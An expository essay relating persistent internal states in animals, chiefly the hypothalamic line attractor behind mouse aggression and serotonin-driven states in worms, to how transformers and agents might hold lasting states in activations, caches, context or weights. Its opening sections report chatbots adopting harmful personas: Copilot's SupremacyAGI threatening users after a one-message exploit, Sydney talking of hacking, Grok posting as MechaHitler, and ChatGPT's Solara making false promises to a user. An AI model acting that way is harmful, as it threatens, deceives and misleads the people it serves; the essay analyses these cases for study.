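# Persistent internal states that change what an AI agent pursues

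## The question, and the systems it is asked about

A persistent internal state is a condition inside an animal or a machine that changes how it responds to many different things and outlasts whatever caused it. Aggression in male mice is a well-studied example. When a rival enters a resident male's cage, activity rises in a small part of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and can stay high for minutes after the experimenter removes the rival. The resident also remains readier to fight. Hashikawa, Hashikawa and colleagues report in their review *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (2017) that an animal that meets a second intruder shortly afterwards is more likely to attack and does so sooner.

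Something that looks similar happened to Microsoft's chatbot Copilot in February 2024. Users found that they could bring out a character named SupremacyAGI with a single message complaining about the chatbot's supposed new name and a legal duty to worship it. Copilot replied in character and demanded worship. When users objected, the character threatened them, according to *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI. Windows Central printed one such exchange, in which a user wrote that he was not comfortable with worship and Copilot threatened to hunt him down with drones. Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and patched the problem within days.

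Outwardly, the mouse and the chatbot both carry on after something sets them off. But the experimenter removed the rival, whereas the user's first message stayed in the conversation, above every later reply. As chatbots give way to agents, systems that act on their own, it matters more whether the two cases are still alike despite that difference. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted a character called Sydney, which declared its love to a journalist and spoke of hacking computers. Sydney could affect the world only through conversation with a person, as The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* points out, but agents that control a computer can affect it without going through a person.

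### Five conditions

The claim that an AI agent can enter a state like the mouse's contains five conditions, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The state is internal. Something inside the system differs, so that the same input now leads to a different response. If a mouse runs faster from a louder noise, only the noise need have changed.
2. The state is broad. It alters many behaviours, including some that have no obvious connection with its cause.
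3. The state is distinct from its alternatives, with few or no stable intermediates. An internal state that meets this condition is a mode.
4. The state is persistent: it outlasts its trigger, which is the event, input or training that put the system into it. The means do not matter here. A self-sustaining state meets a stricter test, because the state itself produces what keeps it going.
5. The state changes what the agent pursues. The measure is the agent's effective objective, the ranking of outcomes that best predicts its choices, whatever anyone told or trained it to pursue.

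Only part of this list comes from neuroscience. *The Emergence and Influence of Internal States* (Flavell, Gogolla and colleagues) describes such states as partly hidden variables, which observers have to infer from behaviour, physiology or brain activity. Its typical features include breadth, which it calls pleiotropy, and persistence. They do not include distinctness, but they do include scalability, meaning that the response grows with the strength of the stimulus. Fear comes in degrees, and a mouse's aggression apparently does too. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) treats that aggression as a graded quantity. An undisputed animal state may therefore fail the test for a mode.

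Partial cases are easy to construct. A mouse with a sprained leg does nearly everything differently for a week, but it probably wants the same things as before. A chatbot that a user has asked to answer in rhyme will keep rhyming whatever the topic, while still trying to answer the question. A model whose developer has trained it to favour one brand of laptop persistently pursues something new, but only in conversations about laptops. None of these is a full case like the mouse's aggression, but a report that a chatbot has "changed" could refer to any of them.

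Users' accounts seldom settle which conditions hold. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes a screenwriter, Micky Small, whose ChatGPT conversations in the spring of 2025 came to feature a character called Solara. Over several weeks, Solara promised Small a meeting with a soulmate and gave a beach and a date, but nobody came. Small recalled that when she asked what had happened, ChatGPT apologized in its generic voice, and soon afterwards Solara's voice returned with excuses. The abrupt return suggests two modes with little between them, but the evidence is one person's memory of a terrible evening, and no one reran the conversation with a different question at that point. Small says she never asked for role play, so even the trigger is uncertain.

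### How a language model produces text

Where a state might sit in such a system depends on how the system is built. Most current chatbots run on a transformer, a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, and a 500-token reply takes about 500 of them.

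The weights are the numbers that training sets, and during ordinary use they stay the same for every token and every user. The activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input. The vector passed from block to block is called the residual stream because each block adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers find that certain directions in this vector space, called features, correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. How far the vector extends along a direction reflects how prominent that feature is at that moment.

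According to *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), attention is the only operation that makes the processing of one token depend on another. At each attention layer the model computes three further vectors from the current token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one, and averages the values in those proportions:

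$$o_t = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $q_t$ is the query at step $t$, the rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values of every token up to $t$, and $d$ is the length of a key. The key works like an index entry, and the value is the content filed under it. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

The keys and values of old tokens do not change, so the software saves them in the KV cache instead of computing them again, and the model can read them at every later step. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) reports that the cache for Llama-3-70B takes 0.33 megabytes of memory per token, so a session of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 gigabytes. Unless the software compresses or discards it, an old entry loses influence only as other tokens take a larger share of the attention, because the shares must sum to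 one.

A model's context is the text it can currently read. In a chatbot, this includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The model takes those replies as input like the rest of the context, so they can influence what it does much later.

How much carries over from one forward pass to the next is disputed. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the passes, and he thinks this is too little to join them into one lasting mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reply that the cache provides a much richer connection. They calculate that when Llama 3 70B predicts what follows token 101, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. Some of the information passed along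 these links does not appear in the text. In their example, a Claude model has to rhyme with a line about grabbing a carrot, and a feature for "rabbit" becomes active before the model has written any of the next line.

The reply is right about quantity, but Birch's observation still largely applies to persistence, because the transcript and the weights together determine what the cache contains. When a conversation moves to another server, operators usually rebuild the cache from the text, a procedure called pre-filling, and get almost exactly the same numbers. (A different model cannot use the old cache and will build its own from the same text.) In ordinary use, then, a state held in the cache may be invisible to a reader of the transcript, but anyone can recreate it by running the same model on that transcript.

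### How training makes an assistant

A model acquires its weights in stages, beginning with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which will continue any text but has no character of its own. Asked for the capital of France, a base model may continue with a list of similar questions, since such lists occur in its training data. Developers avoid this by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which makes a helpful answer the most likely continuation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the assistant in such a dialogue as a character whose lines the model predicts.

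Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the assistant responds as the developer wants. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained a base model on conversations that people had written, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's answers and used reinforcement learning to make the kinds they preferred more likely. More generally, fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Developers, customers and researchers all do it.

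Post-training aims to produce a stable persona, a recurring character with broadly coherent traits and values. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) and other works study persona drift, a gradual departure from that persona during a conversation. This drift doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation starts from the same point, whereas fine-tuning changes that starting point.

### Reinforcement learning agents

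A reinforcement learning agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and, during training, receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect over time. A trained agent can keep acting after its designers have switched the reward off, so we cannot infer what it pursues directly from the reward it was trained on.

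Many such agents have to remember what they can no longer see, and a recurrent network gives them the means. It keeps a hidden state, a vector that the network updates at every step from its previous value and the new observation:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

In this notation $o_t$ is the observation, $h_t$ the hidden state, $\pi$ the policy and $a_t$ the action the agent draws from it. The loop from $h_{t-1}$ to $h_t$ lets activity sustain itself after the input ends. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) used recurrent networks to model lingering activity in the mouse hypothalamus, so the comparison with animals is most direct for recurrent agents. Each step overwrites the fixed-size hidden state, whereas a transformer's KV cache keeps its old entries and grows with every token.

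The two kinds of system also overlap. Reinforcement learning is a normal part of post-training, with the language model as the policy and its tokens as the actions. A language model becomes an agent when software lets it call tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and puts the results back into its context. When a long task outgrows the context, the software compacts the context by replacing older text with a summary, as happens in the coding sessions that *ContextEcho* (2026) examines.

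### Steering and probes

Researchers can look inside these networks far more easily than inside a mouse, because they can record every activation and alter any of them. A probe does the reading. It is a simple classifier or regression that estimates some quantity from a model's activations, in the plainest case a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$, with weights that the researcher fits on labelled examples. Beckmann and Butlin discuss one that tracks how much a model prefers a given task. Steering does the intervening: the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations during a forward pass,

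$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. A common way to find $v$ is to run the model under instructions to display a trait and again under instructions to suppress it, and to subtract one set of average activations from the other.

Probing and steering correspond roughly to recording and stimulation in neuroscience. A probe may detect information in the activations that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but strong enough steering may put the network in a state it would never reach on its own.

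Steering also breaks the rule that text and weights determine the cache. Suppose a researcher steers a model for fifty tokens and then stops. The keys and values from those fifty steps still reflect the steering. Rebuilding the cache from the same text without steering removes that effect. If the model then behaves differently with the rebuilt cache than with the original, the difference must come from the cache, because the text is the same. Fine-tuning can have an effect like steering because, as Beckmann and Butlin explain, a small trained addition to the weights can learn to add a fixed vector on every pass.

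### Where a state could be held

A persistent state has to be stored somewhere. There are five candidate locations, and the most useful way to distinguish them is by what it takes to clear the state from each.

| Place | What it contains | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Current activations | The numbers of the present forward pass | The end of the pass; in a recurrent agent, overwriting or a reset of the hidden state |
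| Cached activations | Keys and values from earlier tokens | Discarding the cache, or rebuilding it from changed text |
| The text so far | Instructions, messages, replies, tool results | Deletion, a new conversation, sometimes compaction |
| External memory | Notes, files and saved facts that the system reads back later | Deleting or correcting the records |
| Weights | Whatever training has written into the network | Further training, or a return to an earlier copy |

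External memory is now common. Companion chatbots depend on it to maintain a relationship across many sessions, so *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Wu, 2026) tests them under several memory settings. A system can also draw on records that are not its own. In July 2025 the Grok bot on the social network X began to post praise of Hitler and call itself MechaHitler. It could read users' reactions in a live feed, and according to Understanding AI, it is plausible that its own notoriety pushed it further into that persona. In support, the article notes that the Grok chatbot on its maker's website, which had no such feedback, did not change in the same way. But the two versions may also have had different instructions, which weakens the comparison. The maker, xAI, blamed an update upstream of the X bot that had added new instructions, including one not to fear offending people who are politically correct.

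The SupremacyAGI conversations pose the same difficulty on a smaller scale. By the time a user objected, the context held both the message that had introduced the character and the model's earlier replies in character. Either could have produced the next threat. A researcher with access to the model could test which one did by sending the same objection in two edited versions of the conversation, one with the opening message deleted and the replies kept, and the other with the message kept and bland replies substituted. If the threats returned only in the version with the original replies, those replies would be sustaining the character.

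## What makes something an internal state in an animal

Removing the rival from the mouse's cage, like deleting the opening message from a Copilot conversation, tests whether anything persists once the cause is gone. Because a mouse leaves no transcript, biologists had to decide which patterns of behaviour count as evidence of an internal state. Flavell and colleagues list five features that internal states often have: persistence, breadth (pleiotropy), scalability, generalizability and valence. Generalizability means that the state also changes responses to stimuli other than the one that caused it. Valence is a positive or negative quality that observers infer from what the animal seeks or avoids. Breadth includes effects on the body, such as changes in heart rate and temperature.

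A state may lack one of these features. A single movement does not count as a state, though a lasting sequence of movements can. An animal can also be in several states at once, such as hunger and fear.

Fear in rats and mice has most of the properties on the list. Experimenters play a tone and follow it with a shock to the feet until the tone alone makes the animal freeze. Stronger shocks produce more freezing, similar tones also produce it, and it can continue well after the tone stops. But researchers disagree about which behaviours best indicate fear and whether it differs from anxiety, and some doubt that anyone can study fear in animals at all.

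Part of that dispute is about words. The list grew out of a proposal by David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs to look in animals for "emotion primitives", features that different emotions share. *Animal emotion*, a review of such proposals, classes their definition of emotion as prescriptive because they took certain features of human emotion and stipulated that the word means those features when applied to an animal. Showing that an animal meets every criterion therefore doesn't establish whether it feels anything.

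### States inferred from behaviour

*Two Different Forms of Arousal in Drosophila Are Oppositely Regulated* (Lebestky, Chang and colleagues, 2009) reported that a rapid series of short air puffs made fruit flies run about frantically. The raised activity lasted about ten minutes, according to *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* (Devineni and Scaplen, 2022). Even after the flies had settled, they reacted more strongly to a single puff than flies with no such experience. The state therefore lasted longer than walking speed alone would have shown. Caltech's announcement at the time said that flies lacking one type of dopamine receptor took much longer to calm down, so the duration depends on the fly's own chemistry as well as on the puffs.

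Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*, repeatedly passed a shadow over flies in an enclosed arena. The flies ran faster and hopped more as the passes accumulated, which is an example of scalability. Feeding flies scattered from the food when the shadow passed and came back only after a delay, which was longer after more passes. The interrupted meal suggests that the state the shadows produced is negative and affects more than escape movements. Gibson said in Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?* that the work cannot settle whether flies have feelings.

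Offering a choice measures valence more directly. Flies that could take a route without air puffs took it, according to IRCN's *visual aversion to scary objects* (2023), an announcement of research at the University of Tokyo. The same team identified a cluster of 20 to 30 neurons as the source of frightened flies' tendency to turn away from what they see.

Pleiotropy is easiest to see in hunger. AGRP neurons in the hypothalamus become active when a mouse needs food, and researchers can also activate them artificially. The mouse then eats if food is available, and if there is none, it eats more later. Through other connections, the same neurons increase attention to the sight and smell of food, suppress fear and aggression, and dull the pain of inflammation. A state that starts outside neurons can have equally wide effects. *Astrocyte-induced internal state transitions reshape brainwide sensory,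 integrative, and motor computations* (2026) examines fish that stop swimming after swimming fails to move them. Their brains then respond less to visual motion, lose the running total of that motion faster, and prepare movements more slowly. Calcium in astrocytes, which are non-neuronal brain cells, rises during the futile swimming. The experimenters found that this rise was necessary and sufficient for the changes.

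Work on male flies shows that recording from the cells that start an internal state may not reveal the state. P1 neurons promote courtship and aggression. Weakly stimulating them in a solitary male may produce no visible change, yet he is more aggressive towards another male he meets after the stimulation ends. According to Devineni and Scaplen, this state lasts ten minutes or more. The P1 neurons stop firing when the stimulation ends, but other neurons, the pCd cells, stay active.

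### How an effect can outlast its cause

Gibson and colleagues could reproduce their flies' behaviour by assuming a leaky integrator, a quantity that adds up its input and slowly loses what it has accumulated. One equation describes it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{x}{\tau} + u(t)$$

Here $x$ is the level of the state, $u(t)$ is the input at time $t$, and $\tau$ is the time constant, which sets how slowly the level decays. Once the input stops, the level follows $x(t) = x_0 e^{-t/\tau}$, where $x_0$ is the level at that moment. It halves in $\tau \ln 2$, or about $0.69\tau$. With a time constant of 100 seconds, half the effect of a brief pulse remains after 69 seconds. With a time constant of one second, half remains after 0.7 seconds and less than one per cent after five seconds.

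A long time constant also lets separate events add up. Suppose identical brief pulses arrive every 20 seconds. If $\tau$ is 100 seconds, 82 per cent of the first pulse remains when the second arrives, and the levels just after the first three pulses are 1, 1.82 and 2.49. If $\tau$ is one second, the level falls almost to zero between pulses.

If $\tau$ is infinite, the leak disappears and $x$ stays at whatever level the input last left it. Every level is then stable, and in a network of many neurons these stable states form a continuous line, called a line attractor. A disturbance that pushes the network off the line soon dies away, while a push along the line lasts. Brains only approximate this, with a long but finite time constant. Their activity moves like a ball in a trough with a slightly sloping floor, which rolls quickly down the wall to the bottom and then creeps along it.

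Under the equation, every level lasts equally well, whether it is 0.4, 0.8 or anything between. A state can therefore persist without being a mode. A mode also needs something else, such as feedback that drives intermediate levels towards one of two ends. So a chatbot whose tone stays altered for fifty messages may have switched to another mode, or it may have moved some way along a continuum and stayed there.

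### The line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus

Aggression in mice depends on the VMHvl, the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. Stimulating certain neurons there makes a mouse attack, and silencing them blocks attack. But when researchers recorded those neurons individually, very few were active specifically during fighting. Nair and colleagues therefore asked whether the neurons' joint activity carried the information about aggression.

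They used existing recordings from six male mice, made through head-mounted miniature microscopes while the mice met intruders. They fitted a model called a recurrent switching linear dynamical system to the recordings. It compresses the activity of all the recorded neurons into a few dimensions, here seven or eight. It also divides the recording into a few types of segment, here three or four, and fits a matrix for each type that predicts activity at one moment from activity at the moment before. The eigenvalues of that matrix give a time constant for each dimension. For example, a dimension that keeps 99 per cent of its value from one second to the next has a time constant of about 100 seconds. The model was given the distance and angle between the animals but no labels for the mice's behaviour.

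One dimension of the neural activity had a time constant of more than 100 seconds (the paper's abstract gives a more cautious figure of over 50), far longer than any other dimension's. About a fifth of the neurons contributed to it. Activity along this dimension, on a normalised scale, averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting, a mild form of aggression, and 0.82 during attack. A single attack lasted about five seconds, but the segments in which attacks were concentrated lasted about 80 seconds, and activity stayed high during the pauses between bites.

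After the experimenters removed the intruder, the activity drifted back down over tens of seconds. In some sessions they put in a second male 30 to 60 seconds later. His arrival pushed the activity off the line, but it soon returned to nearly the same point as before. The time constant also differed between mice, and across 14 animals it accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the share of time spent attacking.

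The paper's line attractor score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest, so it cannot be negative for any data. Nair and colleagues point out that all six mice scored above zero, but this is therefore weak evidence for a line attractor. The comparison with MPOA, a neighbouring region that controls mating, is more useful. The same analysis gave scores close to zero there, and the activity went round in loops whose phases matched sniffing, mounting and intromission. The method evidently does not find a line in every dataset.

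VMHvl produced a second approximate line attractor when males met females, and this one also tracked the progress of the encounter. The two attractors shared only about 8 per cent of their contributing neurons. Aggression and mating thus seem to use largely separate cells, although each varies in degree. This complicates the question of modes, because two states can be distinct without either being all-or-nothing.

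### Could the slowness come from outside?

In the equation, $x$ can change slowly because $\tau$ is long or because the input $u(t)$ is itself slow. A rival's scent might build up in the cage and linger after he leaves, or another brain region might hold the state and pass it on. In either case, VMHvl would follow a slow signal without storing anything. The linear model makes this harder to rule out, because it has to represent almost any slow change as a long time constant.

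Nair and colleagues had partial answers. They refitted the model without the distance and angle data and still obtained a similar slow dimension. The mouse's movements and position predicted only 28 per cent of the variation in that dimension on average. Neither result excludes an unmeasured input, and they wrote that a definitive test would require perturbing the neurons. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* reports a similar limitation in its data from monkeys. Brain activity at the start of each trial behaved like a single stable point, which is compatible with a line attractor but does not show that the points from different trials form one.

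Vinograd and colleagues carried out the perturbation. The technique requires the mouse's head to be held still, so the mouse cannot fight. But many VMHvl neurons that are active when a mouse fights are also active when it watches a fight. In freely moving animals, the neurons that contributed to the slow dimension in the two situations overlapped by about 70 per cent. Vinograd and colleagues therefore let nine restrained mice watch an aggressive male with an intruder, and fitted the model to each mouse. They identified the neurons that contributed most to the slow dimension and those that contributed most to a fast dimension, which responded briefly when an intruder entered.

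Then the experimenters took the other mice away. The neurons carried a light-sensitive protein, so a laser could activate chosen cells one at a time or in small groups. The experimenters stimulated five selected neurons with two-second pulses, leaving 20 seconds between pulses. If VMHvl merely followed an outside signal, the effect of each pulse should have vanished soon after the laser stopped.

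Stimulating slow-dimension neurons in eight mice had effects that added up much as the leaky integrator predicts. Activity declined slowly after each pulse without returning to its original level, so the next pulse raised it further. In seven mice, fast-dimension neurons were stimulated instead. Each pulse pushed the activity off the line, and it fell back to about where it had been. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons from outside both groups moved the activity neither along the line nor off it.

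In a further test, the experimenters moved the activity along the line with slow-dimension pulses, then pushed it off the line with a fast-dimension pulse. The activity returned to its new position on the line. A system with one stable resting point would have returned to the baseline, so this result is the clearest evidence that the activity can remain stable at many points on the line.

The fit with the equation is imperfect because the activity stopped accumulating after the third pulse, whereas a linear integrator with a time constant of 100 seconds would have kept rising. Vinograd and colleagues infer that the line has an end. Flavell and colleagues warn that artificial stimulation can force neurons into patterns that never occur naturally, but here the stimulated cells were about as active as they had been while the mouse watched a fight. More importantly, the stimulation caused no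 obvious change in the restrained animals' behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that the hypothalamus can hold a graded level of activity without following an outside signal, but not that moving the activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive.

In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues studied neurons in the VMHvl of female mice during mating. Nair (2025), in *The neural computation of internal affective states*, reports that they wirelessly stimulated the male's brain to make him break off contact. The female's neural activity along the line attractor then declined slowly, and in some animals it kept rising. The attractor was present only while the female was in oestrus, the fertile phase of her cycle, and it disappeared and returned over the cycle. Whether these neurons can hold the state therefore depends on the phase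 of her cycle.

### What keeps the activity going

The usual explanation of lasting activity is that neurons excite one another in a loop. Vinograd and colleagues looked for such a loop by stimulating one slow-dimension neuron at a time and observing the others. In about 36 per cent of pairs of slow-dimension neurons, one strongly influenced the other. Unstimulated neurons also accumulated activity over successive laser pulses, so the stimulated cells are not the only ones that store it. Across eight mice, the strength of these connections accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in how slowly the activity decayed after the mice had watched a fight, but only 1 per cent of the variation in how fast it had risen. The rise may therefore depend on input from outside the area, even though the persistence depends on connections within the network.

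In simulations with the measured density of connections, this loop could not sustain activity for long enough when it used glutamate, the brain's main fast excitatory transmitter. It succeeded when each signal acted for about 20 seconds and strong inhibition kept the excitation from growing out of control. Slow transmission also made the result less sensitive to the exact number of connections. The obvious candidates for the slow signal were neuropeptides, small protein-like messengers that act for much longer than glutamate.

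Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues tested this by gene editing in *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*. In adult mice, they disrupted the receptors for two neuropeptides, oxytocin and vasopressin, in the VMHvl neurons that control aggression. The mice attacked less, the neurons showed less persistent activity, and the line attractor disappeared. The neurons' overall activity fell only slightly, and it still distinguished males from females and one behaviour from another nearly as well as before. The edited mice could therefore still detect a rival but could not sustain an aggressive state towards him. Mountoufaris said in Caltech's *Decoding the Hidden Signals of Aggression and Arousal in the Brain* that they still fought, but less vigorously.

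This experiment comes closest of all of these to showing that persistence matters for what the animal does, because it removed the persistence and left most other properties of the neurons intact. It still doesn't completely isolate the attractor, since the missing receptors may have had other effects on fighting. It also doesn't locate the whole loop, and Nair's thesis leaves open whether the necessary connections lie inside VMHvl or run through other regions and back. Single cells may also contribute to the persistence. According to *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory*, models that rely on connections alone tend to drift or run out of control unless they are finely tuned, and some neurons can keep firing by their own internal mechanisms.

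Nearly all the evidence for these hypothalamic attractors comes from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech and its collaborators, who share a modelling method. *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025), their own synthesis, says only that approximate line attractors "may" encode the intensity and duration of such states, and it lists the mechanism as an open question.

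## How neuromodulators switch states and change priorities

Oxytocin and vasopressin, which help sustain aggression in male mice, are neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the responses of many neurons instead of passing one specific message from cell to cell. The best known are serotonin, dopamine, noradrenaline and acetylcholine. Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki (2021) explain in *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* that these four spread diffusely and do more than excite or inhibit neurons.

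A simple formula for a neuron's firing rate separates two of their effects:

$$r = \max(0,\; gI + b)$$

Here $I$ is the input, $g$ is the gain, and $b$ is the excitability, or how readily the neuron fires regardless of input. If $g$ doubles from 1 to 2, an input of 5 produces a rate of 10 instead of 5, but a neuron with no input stays silent. If $b$ rises from 0 to 3, the rate rises by 3 with or without input. Hungry fruit flies are an example of changed gain. Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026) found in *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* that the neuropeptide leucokinin strengthens certain neurons' response to the smell of food but has no effect on them when there is no food to smell.

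The third effect is on plasticity, the capacity of connections between neurons to change. Fasting alters synapses in a part of the mouse brain involved in anxiety, but only if neuropeptide Y is present. After fasting, normal mice spend more time in the exposed arms of a maze and take more of the food there. According to *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* (2024), mice without the neuropeptide do not show these increases.

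One chemical can change many behaviours at once because it reaches many cells, and its effect on each cell depends on that cell's receptors. Serotonin has seven main types of receptor, so the same release can quiet one group of neurons and excite another.

### Roaming and dwelling

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have traced two of its states almost cell by cell. On a lawn of the bacteria it eats, the worm alternates between roaming, when it moves fast, seldom turns and covers a lot of ground, and dwelling, when it moves slowly, turns often and stays in one small area. *Molecular and Sensory Basis of a Food Related Two-State Behavior* (Ben Arous, Laffont and Chatenay, 2009) showed that food concentration and the worm's past nutrition determine how it divides its time between the two.

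Flavell, Pokala and colleagues (2013), in *Serotonin and the Neuropeptide PDF Initiate and Extend Opposing Behavioral States*, filmed worms for 90 minutes and fitted a two-state hidden Markov model to infer the worms' unobserved states from their movements. Dwelling, one of the two states, lasted 482 seconds on average. Its durations followed an exponential distribution, so a worm had about a 12 per cent chance of leaving the state in any given minute, however long it had been dwelling.

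Serotonin promotes dwelling, mainly through a receptor called MOD-1. A neuropeptide called PDF (pigment dispersing factor) promotes roaming. Mutant worms show what happens without them:

| Worm | Dwelling | Roaming |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Mean of 482 s | 85% of bouts average 75 s, the rest 520 s |
| No MOD-1 receptor | 69% of bouts average 63 s, the rest 517 s | Longer than normal |
| No PDF receptor | Longer than normal | Shorter than normal, mean of 101 s |
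| Neither receptor | Short | Short |

Worms that lack both receptors still alternate between the two states, so some other part of the nervous system must produce brief versions of each, which the two modulators prolong.

Neuromodulators can also start persistent states. Flavell and colleagues used light to excite the serotonin-producing neurons of roaming worms for one minute. Seventy per cent of the worms began dwelling, against 19 per cent of controls, and they continued after the stimulation for about as long as dwelling naturally lasts. Using light to imitate the PDF signal for one minute made 77 per cent of dwelling worms roam, against 11 per cent of controls, and the roaming also outlasted the light. Silencing the serotonin-producing neurons in dwelling worms had a weaker effect: only 24 per cent began to roam, and they stopped when the light went off.

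Ji and colleagues (2021), in *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*, worked out how the circuit holds a state by recording ten types of neuron in freely moving worms. The crucial cell is NSM, a serotonin-producing neuron whose activity rises about 23 seconds before dwelling begins and then stays high for minutes. The loop works as follows:

1. NSM releases serotonin.
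2. The serotonin inhibits neurons that carry the MOD-1 receptor.
3. When those neurons are active, they promote roaming and inhibit NSM, by a route that also involves neurons with PDF receptors.
4. By silencing them, NSM removes the inhibition that would have stopped its own activity.

NSM was active in much shorter bouts in worms that could not make serotonin or lacked MOD-1. Dwelling therefore sustains itself, because the serotonin released during it suppresses the neurons that would end it.

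In worms without the PDF receptor, by contrast, NSM often became active at the same time as AVB, a PDF-producing neuron that normally drives roaming, and the worms frequently moved at speeds between those of roaming and dwelling. Ji and colleagues therefore did not sort these worms' behaviour into the two states. The 2013 model had to classify intermediate movement as one state or the other, so the table's durations for these worms are less certain than they look. The worms still had long bouts of NSM activity, but their roaming and dwelling were no longer clearly separate. Serotonin makes dwelling persistent, and PDF signalling keeps it distinct from roaming, although these two properties normally occur together.

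The sensory neuron AIA receives about 80 per cent of its synapses from cells that detect chemicals, and it feeds information about food odour into both sides of the circuit. Ji and colleagues put worms on a thin patch of food next to a dense one. The worms roamed more than they did without the dense patch, and they tended to start dwelling when their path began to turn away from it. Silencing AIA reduced the roaming and removed the link between the worms' direction and when they started dwelling. On an even lawn of food, worms with a silenced AIA dwelt less. AIA therefore promotes roaming where there is an odour to follow and dwelling where there is none.

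The states differ in more than locomotion. Cermak, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Whole-organism behavioral profiling reveals a role for dopamine*, recorded 30 worms for six hours each and found that the worms laid eggs most often while roaming. Posture and defecation also differed between the states, but feeding rate did not. Coordinating these changes requires no dedicated wiring. PDF and serotonin have to diffuse only 100 to 200 micrometres to reach the relevant cells, and Flavell and colleagues found that the connections these neuromodulators make do not overlap with the synapses between the same cells.

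Even the number of states depends on what researchers measure. Cermak and colleagues fitted a model to the worm's posture instead of its speed and found nine states: roaming and eight kinds of dwelling, each lasting about ten seconds. The worm has two modes on a scale of minutes and more on a scale of seconds.

### A toy switch

A single equation reproduces the main features of such a circuit:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \tanh(2x + h)$$

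Values of $x$ near +1 represent roaming, and values near −1 represent dwelling. The input $h$, such as a food odour, favours one of these states. The term $-x$ pulls $x$ back towards zero. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1, and the $2x$ inside it is the feedback, which pushes $x$ away from zero in the direction it already lies. Two groups of neurons that inhibit each other have this effect, because each group weakens the inhibition it receives from the other.

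With $h = 0$, the equation has three resting points, at about +0.96, 0 and −0.96. The one at 0 is unstable, since the slightest push sends $x$ away from it. The other two are stable, so the system is bistable, meaning it has two stable states under the same input.

Now suppose that $x$ starts in the lower state and that $h$ changes slowly enough for $x$ to settle at each value:

| Input $h$, in order | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
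|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level $x$ | −0.96 | −0.87 | +0.99 | +0.98 | +0.96 | +0.87 | −0.99 |

When $h$ rises past about 0.53, the lower stable point meets the unstable one and both vanish, so $x$ jumps to the upper stable point. It stays up when $h$ returns to zero, and falls only when $h$ drops below about −0.53. This difference between the two switching points is called hysteresis. Because of it, the present input alone doesn't always determine the state. For example, at $h = 0.4$, $x$ is −0.87 as $h$ rises and +0.98 as $h$ falls.

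A sudden push also has to last long enough to switch the state. If $h$ jumps from 0 to 1, $x$ takes a little over two time units to climb from −0.96 past zero. If the push ends sooner, $x$ returns to −0.96.

The number 2 in the equation sets the strength of the feedback. At any value of 1 or less, the equation has only one resting point for each input, so a modulator that reduced the feedback from 2 to 0.8 would make the state vary smoothly with the input instead of switching. Just below 1, the state returns to rest very slowly. With a feedback of 0.99, the time constant near $x = 0$ is about 100, and the system behaves much like a line attractor. A switch and a graded memory may therefore differ only in the strength of one connection.

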